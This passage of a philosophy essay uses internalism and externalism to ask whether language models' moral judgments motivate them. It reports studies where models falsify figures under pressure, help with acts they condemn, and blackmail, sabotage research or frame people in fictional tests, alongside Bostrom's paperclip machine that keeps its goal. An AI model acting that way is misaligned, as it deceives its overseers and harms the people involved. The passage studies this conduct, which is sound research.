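Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could have all of these skills but lack some further ability that full moral understanding requires. Denham thinks psychopaths lack such an ability.

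The possibility of stronger desires is a serious problem for Häggström's argument. Even unconditional internalism guarantees only some motive, however weak, so a machine that judged killing wrong could be faintly reluctant to kill people and still do it because it wanted paperclips much more. Conditional internalism guarantees even less, because a machine that didn't meet the condition might have no such motive.

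Dung sets these points aside and grants internalism in its strong form, but replies that it is a claim about when something counts as a moral judgment, not about what a clever machine will do. Internalists can accept that someone could write excellent papers on ethics and be completely indifferent to morality, as long as they deny that he would be making genuine moral judgments. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could say that it had used "wrong" only in inverted commas, or hadn't mastered the concept, though Dung remarks that this is not comforting.

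This seems right, and it also shows that (2) is false, because if the machine doesn't genuinely judge that killing is wrong, it doesn't know that killing is wrong either. Someone could defend (2) by insisting that a truly superintelligent machine would have to know this. But according to internalists, such knowledge requires a motive, so she would need a reason to think that intelligence produces that motive, and internalism doesn't supply one.

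The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other, and he cites psychopaths' cognitive deficits as evidence. Dung answers that a machine could become very good at moral reasoning and have no desire to act on it. If it wants only paperclips, for example, it has a reason to keep that goal, because giving it up would usually mean fewer paperclips. But Railton is describing how a superintelligence would normally develop, and doesn't claim that every possible one would be moral. Dung's answer shows that a clever, amoral machine is possible, but not how likely training is to produce one.

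### What language models say and what they do

Existing models are far from Bostrom's imaginary machine, but researchers can compare what these models say with what they do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that the gap widens sharply when models carry out tasks as agents instead of just answering questions.

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used 248 scenarios to test whether models act on the moral judgments they state. In one, Dana works in a hospital office. The average wait in the emergency room was 38 minutes, but the hospital will get a bonus if she reports less than 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including hers. She can report 38 minutes, change some of the figures and report 29, or ask for more time. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently said that Dana should report the true figure. When separate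 prompts told the model that it was Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

Reblitz-Richardson then looked at the scenarios in which this model was at least sometimes tempted. When something such as a bonus or a job was at stake, the model usually did what it had judged wrong in 19% of these scenarios, compared with 10% when nothing was at stake. These percentages don't measure how often the model contradicts itself in general, because its own behaviour determined which scenarios counted. The difference was also barely distinguishable from chance, although a more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model gave to each option, confirmed that pressure widened the gap between its judgments and its choices.

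The result depended on how developers had trained the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 began as the same network but were trained differently as assistants. Across a larger set of 586 scenarios, pressure widened the gap between acting and judging by 2.8 percentage points in Meta's model and by 0.1 in Tulu 3, too little to distinguish from zero.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, with 47 people. Each answered a questionnaire about ten values, such as benevolence, security and achievement, and then chose what to do in everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts. The values they claimed correlated only weakly with the values their choices expressed, at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Most of these values aren't specifically moral, and choosing an option in a written dilemma is barely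 an action. But the comparison is useful because the people were nearly as inconsistent as the models, and nobody would conclude from this that the people had no motive to live by their values.

A third study, *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, tested GPT-5 on acts that most people condemn although they harm nobody. GPT-5 consistently condemned them too, but often helped with them when asked. It always refused in a comparison case where the person had malicious intentions. GPT-5 seems indifferent to its own verdicts when it helps with acts it condemns, but it may not be, since plenty of people think an act is wrong but that adults should be free to do it, and some of them would help.

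### Unmoved, outmatched or not judging?

Suppose a model states that falsifying the waiting time is wrong and then falsifies it. As with the robber, an unconditional internalist can say either that the model had some motive to be honest but the pressure was stronger, or that it never judged the falsification wrong. The second option is more tempting here than with a psychopath. A model learns moral words from an enormous record of what people call wrong, so it is easy to suspect that it is only reporting their standards.

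An externalist can say that the model made a moral judgment and wasn't moved by it, but externalism doesn't imply that everything that produces moral sentences makes moral judgments. If she thinks that language models have no beliefs, she will agree with the internalist that the model made no moral judgment, though for a different reason. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) adds that an externalist could also think an AI system capable of committing itself to act on its moral judgments, even if those judgments don't motivate it by themselves. So the model's behaviour won't change either philosopher's mind, because they disagree about what counts as a moral judgment. A psychopath's behaviour doesn't change their minds for much the same reason.

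Even if everyone agreed that a model made moral judgments, a gap between its words and its conduct wouldn't show that it lacked motivation. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, define a model's moral motivation as consistency between the principles it states and its outputs, so an inconsistent model lacks moral motivation by definition. The same definition would imply that a man who says people should help their friends, but lies to get out of driving one to the airport, has no moral motivation, even if he had some motive to help.

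In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, the judgment may also not have been present when the model acted. The model gave its verdict on Dana in one exchange, after reasoning about it, and acted in another, where it had to reply immediately with a single letter. It may have "acted against its judgment" only in the sense that it would have answered differently if it had reasoned first. Kennett and Fine raised a similar doubt about Elliot's answers to questions about characters in stories.

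To find out whether a model's moral judgments motivate it, we first need a definition of motivation that could apply to a machine. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) uses a purely behavioural one. Five models rated, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do various tasks, and in separate sessions chose between pairs of tasks. They tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. The paper doesn't claim that the models felt anything. By this behavioural definition, a model would have a moral motive if judging an act wrong made the model even slightly less likely to do it.

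Reblitz-Richardson provides some evidence of such an effect. Both OLMo-3 and Meta's model did the wrong thing less often if they first reasoned about what was at stake than if they first did an unrelated task of the same length. But in scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't there, reasoning made OLMo-3 more likely to follow the rule. Perhaps the rule influenced the model, rather than a judgment about right and wrong.

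### Can training connect the two?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in *Teaching Claude Why* that teaching a model to give ethical advice can change how it acts. They used fictional situations in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time. Training it on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

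The researchers then tried conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. A relatively small set of these conversations reduced the misconduct almost to zero, although the model never had to act in them. The model also behaved better in a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the misconduct rate was 19%.

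Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. An internalist might welcome this, since she would expect better moral understanding to improve the model's motives. But an externalist can say that the training improved the model's moral reasoning and separately made it more inclined to behave well, much as Sinhababu thinks guilt produces both a belief and a motive. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it measured the model's conduct but not whether its moral understanding had changed.

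Good advice also doesn't reliably lead to good conduct. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic, says that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If a model's moral statements are genuine judgments, this is what externalists would expect, since the connection between judgment and conduct seems to depend on the details of training. An internalist has to say that those details also determine whether the model is making moral judgments.
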